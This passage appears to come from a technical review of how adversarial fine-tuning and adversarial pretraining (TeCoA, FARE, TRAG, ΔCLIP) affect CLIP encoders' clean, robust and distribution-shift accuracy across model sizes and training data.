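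The ViT-B/16 figure for FARE is doubtful, though, because that encoder scored 70.7% on Cars, 5.5 points more than the original CLIP, whereas FARE lowered accuracy on Cars in the other comparisons. The encoder may have started from different pretrained weights. If it had lost 14.1 points on Cars, as FARE-4 did with a ViT-L/14, its mean loss would be 1.2 points larger and most of the apparent benefit of finer patches would disappear.

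The robust accuracies from this study are hard to believe. On the group of general object datasets, AutoAttack at 4/255 lowered the FARE ViT-B/16's accuracy only from 66.6% to 65.4%. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, an attack of that size cut FARE-4's accuracy almost in half. Perhaps the attacks did not target the fine-tuned weights. This problem does not affect the clean-accuracy losses above.

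The averages also conceal opposite trends. FARE's losses in points for the four groups were:

| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (six datasets, including ImageNet) | 17.1 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-grained (pets, flowers, food, cars) | 19.2 | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| Scenes and countries | 15.6 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| Specialised (aircraft, satellite images, textures, tissue) | 8.2 | 11.2 | 14.1 |

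From the smallest encoder to the largest, the loss in zero-shot accuracy halved on general objects but nearly doubled on specialised images. TeCoA's losses also fell on general objects, from 16.4 to 10.4 points, and rose on specialised images, from 10.8 to 16.2 points.

A likely reason the loss grows with model size is that robust encoders of every size do badly on specialised images, while the original CLIP improves with size. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, the original gained 10.9 points on these images and the FARE encoder gained 5.0. Whether size appears to help therefore depends partly on how many specialised datasets a study includes.

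### Four encoders at 2/255

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned encoders of four designs on ImageNet. RN101 is a ResNet, an older kind of network that scans the image with small filters instead of dividing it into patches. Each cell gives mean clean and robust accuracy over the same 16 datasets.

| Encoder | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 31.65% / 16.45% | 51.87% / 20.26% | 55.39% / 29.54% |
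| ViT-B/32 | 49.20% / 26.33% | 57.09% / 29.34% | 59.60% / 35.09% |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.38% / 30.18% | 60.28% / 32.69% | 62.95% / 39.08% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.12% / 39.99% | 69.06% / 45.03% | 70.78% / 49.54% |

Among the Vision Transformers, both accuracies rise with each increase in model size. It is unclear whether the loss shrinks, because the original CLIP also improves with size, and the published comparison gives the original's mean accuracy only for ViT-B/32 (65.60%). *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that its method beats earlier ones on larger encoders, but that result compares methods rather than model sizes.

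One can still compare methods on the same encoder, because they start from the same original model and its accuracy cancels out. TRAG's lead over TeCoA in clean accuracy is 23.7 points on RN101, 10.4 on ViT-B/32, 9.6 on ViT-B/16 and 6.7 on ViT-L/14, so the choice of method matters less on the largest encoder. FARE's lead over TeCoA shrinks in the same order, from 20.2 points to 4.9, but in tests by Nie and colleagues it was larger on ViT-L/14 (6.6 points) than on ViT-B/32 (5.5 points).

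Two other studies allow a rough estimate of the missing mean for the original ViT-L/14. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, which share 14 of the 16 datasets, the original ViT-L/14 averaged 9.3 points more than the original ViT-B/32. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original ViT-L/14 on 13 of the 16, where it averaged 11.5 points more than Cui and colleagues' original ViT-B/32. Adding these differences to the original ViT-B/32 mean of 65.6% gives estimates of 74.9% and 77.1%.

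| Method | Loss with ViT-B/32 | Estimated loss with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 16.4 points | 10.8 to 13.0 points |
| FARE | 8.5 points | 5.8 to 8.0 points |
| TRAG | 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.3 points |

TeCoA loses clearly less accuracy with ViT-L/14 under both estimates. FARE's loss shrinks by between half a percentage point and almost three points, and TRAG's may not shrink at all. As a share of the original accuracy, all three losses are smaller with ViT-L/14. The ranges are rough because the studies use different datasets and probably different prompt wording.

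### Encoders larger than ViT-L/14

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the largest adversarially fine-tuned encoders in these comparisons. Their paper, *Robustness in Both Domains*, mainly presents LEAF, a method that makes CLIP's text encoder resistant to single-character changes. They also extended FARE at 2/255 to two larger image encoders, a ViT-H/14 and a ViT-g/14, which has about a billion parameters. The results below cover the 13 zero-shot datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used, and in the robust models both the image and text encoders are robust.

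| Encoder | Original, clean | Robust model, clean | Loss | Loss as a share of the original | Robust model, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 points | 7.4% | 41.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 70.9% | 7.0 points | 9.0% | 45.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 7.9 points | 10.3% | 41.7% |

Across these three models, the loss grows with size, both in percentage points and as a share of the original accuracy. The robust ViT-H/14 is still the most accurate of the three on both clean and attacked images, because it started from a better original model.

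The two larger encoders had much less training than ViT-L/14, which had 20,000 steps of 128 images each. That is about 2.6 million images, or two passes through ImageNet. To save computation, the researchers gave the larger two only 10,000 steps each, and they also halved the batch size for ViT-g/14. It therefore processed about 0.6 million images, and the other larger encoder processed about 1.3 million. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest the smaller batch as a reason for ViT-g/14's weak results on ImageNet. Longer training might improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy for both larger encoders.

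The models also differ in pretraining. The ViT-L/14 is OpenAI's CLIP, while the other two come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on about two billion image-caption pairs from LAION.

One dataset, PCAM, also distorts the comparison. The original ViT-L/14 model was close to chance on it, and robust training raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 59.9%. Without PCAM, the losses are 6.3, 7.2 and 8.3 points, or 8.6%, 9.0% and 10.5% of the original accuracy, so ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 lose almost the same share.

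On individual datasets, neither of these two encoders is consistently better at keeping its accuracy. The losses in points were:

| Dataset | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 10.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Pets | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| EuroSAT | 34.7 | 38.1 | 36.6 |

The ViT-H/14 did better than the ViT-L/14 on cars, textures and pets, and worse on tiny photographs and satellite images. It lost 13.1 points on CIFAR-100, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured a loss of 2.0 points for their FARE-2 ViT-L/14. That difference alone adds about 0.9 points to the ViT-H/14's mean loss.

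The robust text encoder also accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured its effect on ImageNet, the source dataset for the image encoders.

| Encoder | Original | Robust image encoder only | Both encoders robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 72.0% |

Making the text encoder robust lowered accuracy by another 2.1 points with ViT-L/14 but did not lower it with ViT-H/14. If the pattern is similar on the zero-shot datasets, the ViT-L/14 image encoder accounts for less of that model's 5.3-point loss than the table of zero-shot results suggests, and the ViT-H/14 image encoder's disadvantage is larger than it appears there.

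The researchers lacked the computing power to train the image encoder of ViT-bigG/14, the largest OpenCLIP model they used, or the largest models of EVA-CLIP, another CLIP family with models of up to 18 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a robust ViT-H/14 from scratch, but there is no matching non-robust model to compare it with.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) starts from large image classifiers that are already robust and trains a single linear layer to map their features into the embedding space of CLIP's ViT-L/14. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, classifiers of sizes H and G had higher zero-shot robust accuracy than the other robust models. The paper credits large-scale adversarial training and the use of CLIP's text encoder during that training, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. Higher robust accuracy also does not show that these models lost less clean accuracy.

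### SigLIP and CoCa

Encoders of the same size can lose very different amounts of accuracy. Cui and colleagues repeated their CC3M fine-tuning and retrieval tests with SigLIP, which has a ViT-B/16 like CLIP's, and with CoCa, which has a ViT-L/14 and also learns to write captions. The table averages four success rates on clean data, for finding the right caption and the right image in both Flickr30k and COCO.

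| Model | Original | TeCoA's loss | FARE's loss | TRAG's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 57.8% | 9.2 points | 3.6 points | −0.2 points (a gain) |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 15.7 points | 8.4 points | 3.9 points |
| CoCa, ViT-L/14 | 68.0% | 10.9 points | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |

SigLIP lost more than twice as much zero-shot accuracy as CLIP with FARE, although their encoders have the same size and patch width. SigLIP may have lost more because its original embeddings were better, which left more for fine-tuning to damage. Or CLIP may have gained more from training to match CC3M's images and captions, which would hide part of its loss.

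SigLIP and CoCa had almost the same original accuracy, but CoCa, which has the larger encoder, lost about a third less accuracy under all three methods. With FARE, CoCa also succeeded in more searches under attack (42.8%, compared with 35.8% for SigLIP). This is some evidence that a larger encoder helps when the original accuracy is equal, although the two models also differ in their pretraining.

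In classification, the kind of pretraining mattered about as much as model size. After FARE fine-tuning on CC3M, SigLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 68.46% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, 9.1 points above CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 1.2 points below CoCa's larger ViT-L/14.

### Why these results do not give a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a result from the size of a model, such as

$$\text{loss} = a\,N^{-b}$$

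where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants fitted to measurements. Researchers have studied such laws for supervised robust classifiers. For FARE at 4/255 there are only two sizes, and a formula with two constants fits any two positive losses exactly. With 86 million parameters for ViT-B/32 and 307 million for ViT-L/14, the fit gives

$$b = \frac{\ln(15.5/12.0)}{\ln(307/86)} \approx 0.20$$

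so doubling the size would cut the loss by about 13%. A ViT-H/14, with 632 million parameters, should then lose 14% fewer points than a ViT-L/14. In the experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it lost 32% more, or 14% more without PCAM. Their lower budget, shorter training and different pretraining could all have caused the mismatch, so it does not refute the formula. But no other measurement supports it either.

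The comparisons that include the original model's clean classification accuracy together cover five Vision Transformer designs, and no study tested more than three of them. The published tables give one figure per encoder and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of about one percentage point could be due to chance.

If limited capacity causes the loss, the loss should shrink as encoders grow. It does shrink from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, at least as a share of the original accuracy, but finer patches and better original embeddings could produce the same pattern. Beyond ViT-L/14, a fair test would compare encoders pretrained on the same data and fine-tuned for the same number of steps.

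## Adversarial pretraining from scratch

ΔCLIP, the robust model that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Double Visual Defense*, classifies clean ImageNet images about as accurately as OpenAI's ViT-L/14. However, a non-robust model of the same size as ΔCLIP, trained on the same image collection, is 7 points more accurate. Robust training probably accounts for 2 to 5 of those points, and differences in captions and training length probably account for the rest.

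### Training ΔCLIP

ΔCLIP's image encoder starts from random weights, so it has no earlier abilities to lose. Forgetting cannot explain its lower zero-shot accuracy, although it explains part of the accuracy lost by TeCoA.

The images come from DataComp-1B. Half of the captions used in training are the originals from the web, and half are synthetic. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) produced the synthetic captions in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, using a version of LLaVA built on Meta's LLaMA-3 language model to describe all of the roughly 1.3 billion images. The synthetic captions average 49 words, compared with 10 for the originals.

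Because the text encoder is frozen, each caption's embedding is a fixed target for the attacked image. ΔCLIP also has a captioning loss, for which a decoder predicts the caption one word at a time from the encoder's output. In its usual form, this loss is

$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_{t} \log p\big(w_t \,|\, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, x'\big)$$

where x′ is the attacked image and w_t is the t-th word. The contrastive loss only requires the encoder to keep whatever separates an image from the others in its batch. Predicting a 49-word description requires more detail.

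Training has three stages, with image size and the number of PGD steps increasing from one to the next. The perturbation budget is 4/255 earlier in training and 8/255 in the final stage, twice the highest budget in the fine-tuning studies.

| Stage | Image width | Patches per image | PGD steps | Samples | Estimated share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
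| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 128 million | 20% |

### Why attack steps multiply the cost

Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass to the one that updates the weights, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute as training without them. Wang and colleagues give the same rule for training LLaVA with attacks. The factor can be a little lower because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights.

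If the encoder's computation is roughly proportional to the number of patches, the total is

$$C \propto \sum_{s} n_s\, m_s\,(k_s + 1)$$

where stage s has n_s samples, m_s patches per image and k_s attack steps. For ΔCLIP, this comes to about 3.5 times the computation of the same three stages without attacks. Using 336-pixel images and four attack steps throughout would have cost almost nine times as much as the staged schedule.

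Starting with small images follows the CLIPA approach. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) introduced it after finding that the larger the encoders, the shorter the sequences of image and text tokens that can be used to train them. A ViT-H/14 trained using CLIPA matched OpenCLIP's encoder of the same size with about a fifteenth of the computation.

Even so, ΔCLIP's week of training on 512 TPU v4 cores came to roughly 86,000 core-hours.

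### ImageNet results

Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with the same attack and number of test images as Schlarmann and colleagues, but drew a different random sample.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Clean-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 14.8 points |
| TeCoA-4, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 32.4 points |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 35.4 points |

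ΔCLIP has almost the same clean accuracy as TeCoA-4 and is 17.5 points more accurate under attack, even though its result is zero-shot and TeCoA-4's is supervised.

The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from pretraining with attacks, because ΔCLIP also has about twice as many parameters as either fine-tuned model, processed far more attacked images, and ended its training on stronger attacks. Its higher resolution probably did not make the test easier, since it lets the attacker change 338,688 values per image instead of 150,528.

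### Nine other datasets

The difference between ΔCLIP and the fine-tuned models is much larger outside ImageNet. The OpenCLIP model in the table has the same architecture as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but was trained on LAION-400M.

| Dataset | OpenAI ViT-L/14, clean | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, clean | FARE-4, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE-4, robust at 4/255 | ΔCLIP, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
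| CalTech | 83.3 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| DTD | 55.3 | 60.5 | 43.8 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 62.3 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Aircraft | 31.6 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 75.6 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
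| Pets | 93.2 | 91.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
| Mean | 72.7 | 73.4 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP's mean clean accuracy is 0.3 points above that of OpenAI's encoder and 16.4 points above FARE-4's. ΔCLIP is more accurate than OpenAI's encoder on five of the nine datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models lose so much accuracy here because ImageNet is so narrow that they overfit to it.

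Pretraining data can affect such comparisons. Between the two non-robust models, switching from OpenAI's data to LAION-400M raised accuracy by 11.7 points on Cars and 5.2 on DTD. ΔCLIP's gains over OpenAI's encoder on these datasets are 13.8 and 4.7 points, so the difference in web data could account for most or all of these gains.

ΔCLIP's biggest lead over FARE-4 in robust accuracy is on Cars, where it scores about 75 points higher, or almost seven times as high. About 28 points of that lead come from ΔCLIP's higher clean accuracy, and the other 47 come from its smaller drop under attack (3.7 points, versus 51.1 for FARE-4).

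A gap of 3.7 points is surprisingly small for a dataset of similar car models. Attacks remove a quarter of ΔCLIP's accuracy on Aircraft, which also requires fine distinctions, and 44% on CIFAR-100. Web images probably include many cars captioned with their make and model, which could help ΔCLIP separate car categories by wide margins. With 1,000 test images, chance could shift the gap by about 2 points, but it would still be small.

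EuroSAT is again the exception. ΔCLIP is 24.8 points less accurate there than OpenAI's encoder, and under attack it does worse than a model that always gives the same answer. ΔCLIP was never fine-tuned on ImageNet, so that cannot be the cause. It is therefore more plausible that robust encoders respond less to the faint textures that distinguish types of land. DataComp-1B could also be a poor source of satellite images, and testing a non-robust model trained on it would settle that.

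### Retrieval and the synthetic captions

Retrieval tests probably overstate ΔCLIP's performance because half of its training captions are synthetic. Li and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic captions without any attacks. They trained a ViT-B/16 on different mixtures of real and synthetic captions and tested it on ImageNet and on retrieval in COCO and Flickr30k, again counting how often the top result was correct.

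| Training captions | ImageNet accuracy | COCO, finding the caption | COCO, finding the image | Flickr30k, finding the caption | Flickr30k, finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% | 84.2% | 63.0% |
| Half original, half synthetic | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% | 85.9% | 66.7% |
| Synthetic only | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% | 74.1% | 53.5% |

Training on the equal mixture, which ΔCLIP also uses, improved all four retrieval scores by 1.7 to 5.0 points. A robust model trained on this mixture could therefore match the retrieval accuracy of an ordinary CLIP trained only on web captions, even if adversarial training had lowered its own.

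On ImageNet, the same mixture lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. An example in the paper suggests why. The original caption of a photograph is "Western Kingbird", while the synthetic one describes a small gray and yellow bird on a branch without naming the species. Zero-shot classification depends on names, so a model trained on fewer of them should do worse. Part of ΔCLIP's loss on ImageNet may therefore come from the synthetic captions rather than from adversarial training.

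### Captioning and question answering with LLaVA

LLaVA keeps almost all of its performance on clean images when it uses ΔCLIP as its image encoder. On COCO it scored 120.1 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, compared with 121.7 with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 106.8 with FARE-4. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 100.1 with ΔCLIP, 4.4 with OpenAI's encoder and 52.8 with FARE-4.

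In question answering, the apparent loss of accuracy from robustness depends on the resolution of the reference model. Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with OpenAI's standard ViT-L/14 in one set of tests and with the 336-pixel version in another, and two datasets appear in both.

| Dataset | ΔCLIP's lead over the standard encoder | ΔCLIP's lead over the 336-pixel encoder |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 3.3 points | −0.7 points |
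| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 5.7 points | −1.0 points |

The two sets of tests also differ in other details, but the change of sign is consistent with the difference in resolution. ΔCLIP trailed the 336-pixel encoder on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, usually by only a point or two.

A further experiment keeps ΔCLIP as the starting encoder and changes how LLaVA learns to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues did this once on clean images, once with attacks at 4/255 and once with attacks at 8/255. The adversarial versions also continued to train the image encoder, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. On VQAv2, the results were:

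| Attacks during instruction training | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy remained even when starting from a web-scale robust encoder. Attacks at 4/255 during instruction training lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point, and attacks at 8/255 lowered it by 5.3 points.

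### A non-robust ViT-H/14 trained on the same images

The claim that ΔCLIP loses little or no clean accuracy rests on comparisons with smaller models trained on other data. A closer comparison is the ordinary ViT-H/14 that Li, Wang and Xie (2023) trained in *CLIPA-v2*, which reached 81.8% on ImageNet. Like ΔCLIP, it was trained on DataComp-1B and finished at 336 pixels. Its last two stages used the same image widths and numbers of samples as ΔCLIP's, but its first stage used 12.8 billion samples at 84 pixels instead of 5.12 billion at 112.

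ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet ranges from slightly above the reference model's to 7 points below it, depending on the reference. Li, Tu and colleagues trained Recap-CLIP (third row) with 20% synthetic captions.

| Non-robust reference | Training images | Image width | ImageNet accuracy | ΔCLIP's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 224 pixels | 74.9% | 0.1 points |
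| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 336 pixels | 76.2% | 1.4 points |
| Recap-CLIP ViT-L/16 | DataComp-1B | 224 pixels | 74.2% | −0.6 points |
| CLIPA-v2 ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 336 pixels | 80.3% | 5.5 points |
| CLIPA-v2 ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 336 pixels | 81.8% | 7.0 points |

The last row is the best match. Its 7.0-point gap is about 9% of the reference model's accuracy. Recap-CLIP is useful as a lower bound because it has half as many parameters as ΔCLIP and processed fewer than half as many samples. With ΔCLIP's size and training length, Recap-CLIP should have scored higher than 74.2%, so ΔCLIP's slight lead is not evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

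### How much of the 7 points comes from robust training

Two other differences between ΔCLIP and the CLIPA-v2 model probably explain part of the loss. One is the synthetic captions. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, an equal mix of synthetic and original captions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points. When Li and colleagues used a larger text encoder with the same mix, accuracy was only 1.2 points below the original model's.

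The second is training length. ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion samples and the CLIPA-v2 model about 13.4 billion. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) fitted the ImageNet error rate E of non-robust models to the training computation C:

$$E = a\,C^{-b}$$

with b equal to 0.11 for one family of models and 0.16 for another. Doubling the computation thus lowers the error rate by 7% to 10%. Leaving out the attack steps, ΔCLIP's schedule needs about 20% less computation in the image encoder than CLIPA-v2's, because its first stage has fewer samples but larger images. This would raise an error rate of 18.2% by about half a point. If the number of samples matters more than the computation spent on each, the increase could be as much as 2.6 points.

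Subtracting the largest estimates of the effects of captions and training length from the 7.0 points leaves 1.9, and subtracting the smallest leaves 5.3. Robust training therefore probably lowers ΔCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 2 to 5 points. This range is rough because the estimates come from models that are smaller than ΔCLIP or trained differently, and because the effects may not be additive. It also includes any effect of the captioning loss and the frozen text encoder.

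The other nine datasets have no equally close reference, but accuracies measured by Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow a guess at ΔCLIP's loss. Over 13 zero-shot datasets, including these nine, the original OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 they tested was 6.3 points more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. If a non-robust version of ΔCLIP had the same lead over ViT-L/14, it would average about 79% on the nine datasets, and ΔCLIP's loss would be about 6 points. FARE-4 lost 16.1 points on the same datasets relative to the CLIP it started from. Adversarial pretraining thus seems to avoid much, but not all, of the accuracy loss seen with fine-tuning.

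### Everything that differs from OpenAI's encoder

ΔCLIP differs from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in at least eight ways. Experiments on non-robust models indicate how several of these differences are likely to affect ImageNet accuracy.

| Factor | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | ΔCLIP | Effect in non-robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 307 million parameters | About 632 million | +1.5 points (ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14, same data and schedule) |
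| Images | 400 million private pairs | About 1.3 billion pairs, DataComp-1B | +2.7 points (LAION-2B to DataComp-1B, same ViT-H/14) |
| Captions | From the web | Half web, half synthetic | −1.2 to −2.5 points |
| Resolution | 224 pixels | 336 pixels | +1.4 points, together with longer training at 224 |
| Samples processed | About 13 billion | About 5.8 billion | Negative, size uncertain |
| Loss | Contrastive | Contrastive and captioning | Unknown |
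| Text encoder | Trained with the image encoder | Trained earlier, then frozen | Unknown |
| Attacks in training | None | Up to 8/255 | – |

The first, second and fourth estimates come from the CLIPA models. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B improved from 77.7% to 79.1% after more training at 224 pixels and a final stage at 336. The CLIPA-v2 model followed the same schedule on DataComp-1B and reached 81.8%. Better images alone added 2.7 points, which could hide a similar loss of accuracy from robustness training in any comparison with older models.

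The three positive effects add up to 5.6 points. This total is only a rough guide, because the data comparison starts from LAION-2B rather than OpenAI's private collection. Still, ΔCLIP's other advantages are large enough to offset a loss of several points, so one would expect equal accuracy even with such a loss.

### Smaller models and hybrids

Wang and colleagues also released a smaller version, *delta clip l14 224*, whose name indicates a ViT-L/14 that takes 224-pixel images. It would match OpenAI's encoder in size and resolution, removing two of the eight differences. The model card lists no accuracies, and its description refers to the larger ViT-H/14. The natural comparison would be an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B at 224 pixels, which reaches 79.2% on ImageNet.

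AdvXL, an earlier family of robust encoders, also begins with CLIP-style adversarial pretraining on web data but then trains on attacked ImageNet images. Other groups have tested these encoders by fitting a linear map from their features to CLIP's. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two largest kept strong zero-shot performance with this map. In *Robust-LLaVA*, smaller robust classifiers fell below 60% robust accuracy on every dataset after a similar mapping, while the large ones kept their robustness. This difference may be due to training data rather than size, because only the large encoders had seen web-scale image-text data.

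AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, is a small hybrid that starts from a clean CLIP but trains on attacked web images. It used less than a thousandth as many image-text pairs as DataComp-1B contains, and its most accurate version still lost 4.5 points of zero-shot accuracy at a budget of only 1/255. A larger hybrid could start from the non-robust CLIPA-v2 model and run only ΔCLIP's second and third stages. That would take about half of ΔCLIP's computation, by the estimate above, and the loss in clean accuracy could be measured directly against the starting model.

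No other group seems to have published a comparable run from random weights. The most informative control for ΔCLIP would repeat its three stages with the same captions, losses and frozen text encoder, but without attacks. This would need less than a third of the original computation. CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14 cost about $14,000 to train, and the control would need roughly 80% as much computation in the image encoder, so it would probably cost around $11,000 plus the cost of the captioning decoder.

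## Accuracy under natural changes in the images

Adversarial fine-tuning can raise CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet while more than halving it on harder photographs of the same kinds of object. TeCoA-2 gained 4.6 points on ImageNet's test images but fell from 70.8% to 32.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that an earlier classifier had mislabeled. Categories missing from ImageNet may have caused the losses on cars and flowers, but they cannot explain this drop, because all the ImageNet-A photographs belong to ImageNet categories.

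### Five test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural from synthetic distribution shifts. In a natural shift, the test images differ from the training images but nobody has altered them. Attacks and artificial blur are synthetic, because someone modifies existing images. Five test sets cover natural shifts from ImageNet, with image counts for the first four from *MINT* (2025):

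- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs in all 1,000 categories. Its makers followed a collection procedure similar to the original one, so, according to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), it tests natural changes in sampling and collection.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. Its makers downloaded many labelled images and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
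- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions in 200 categories.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 categories.
- ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings, and shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

Accuracies on different test sets are not directly comparable, because a set with fewer categories offers fewer wrong answers. This helps explain why CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R, which has 200 categories, than on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

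### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a line to the 78 that had ordinary training. The line relates the logits of the two accuracies, where the logit of x is ln(x/(1 − x)):

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

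Here β(x) is the accuracy on shifted images expected of an ordinary classifier with ImageNet accuracy x, and ρ is the effective robustness of classifier f. On a graph of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, ρ is the classifier's height above the line for β. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses the same calculation with the average accuracy over several shifted sets.

Suppose a = 1 and b = −1. If a classifier has 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the logit of its accuracy is 1.10, so the line predicts a logit of 0.10 on the shifted set, which is 52.5% accuracy. If the classifier scores 60% there, its effective robustness is 7.5 points. If more training raises its ImageNet accuracy to 80% without changing its shifted accuracy, the prediction rises to 59.5% and its effective robustness falls to 0.5 points.

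Gains in effective robustness are often small. For a large classifier trained with 300 million extra images, the line predicted an 8.6-point drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so the classifier's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

Effective robustness can also rise while accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness. This is the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training method causes, which is the clean-accuracy loss with its sign reversed. On a test that scores classifiers on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

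### Results for the robust encoders

Wang and colleagues, who trained ΔCLIP, measured clean accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. The last column is the mean over the shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 57.8 |
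| FARE-2 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| TeCoA-4 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
| FARE-4 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 53.3 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 67.1 |

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original and the four fine-tuned encoders on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and their results are within 0.1 points of these.

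TeCoA-2 lost 38.3 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 21.3 on ObjectNet, but only 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. FARE-2 had a similar pattern with smaller losses. It dropped to 40.6% on ImageNet-A but scored 59.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, where the original encoder scored 59.6%. The encoders trained at 4/255 lost more on every dataset. Averages over the usual zero-shot datasets don't reflect most of this loss, because they often include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but not ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

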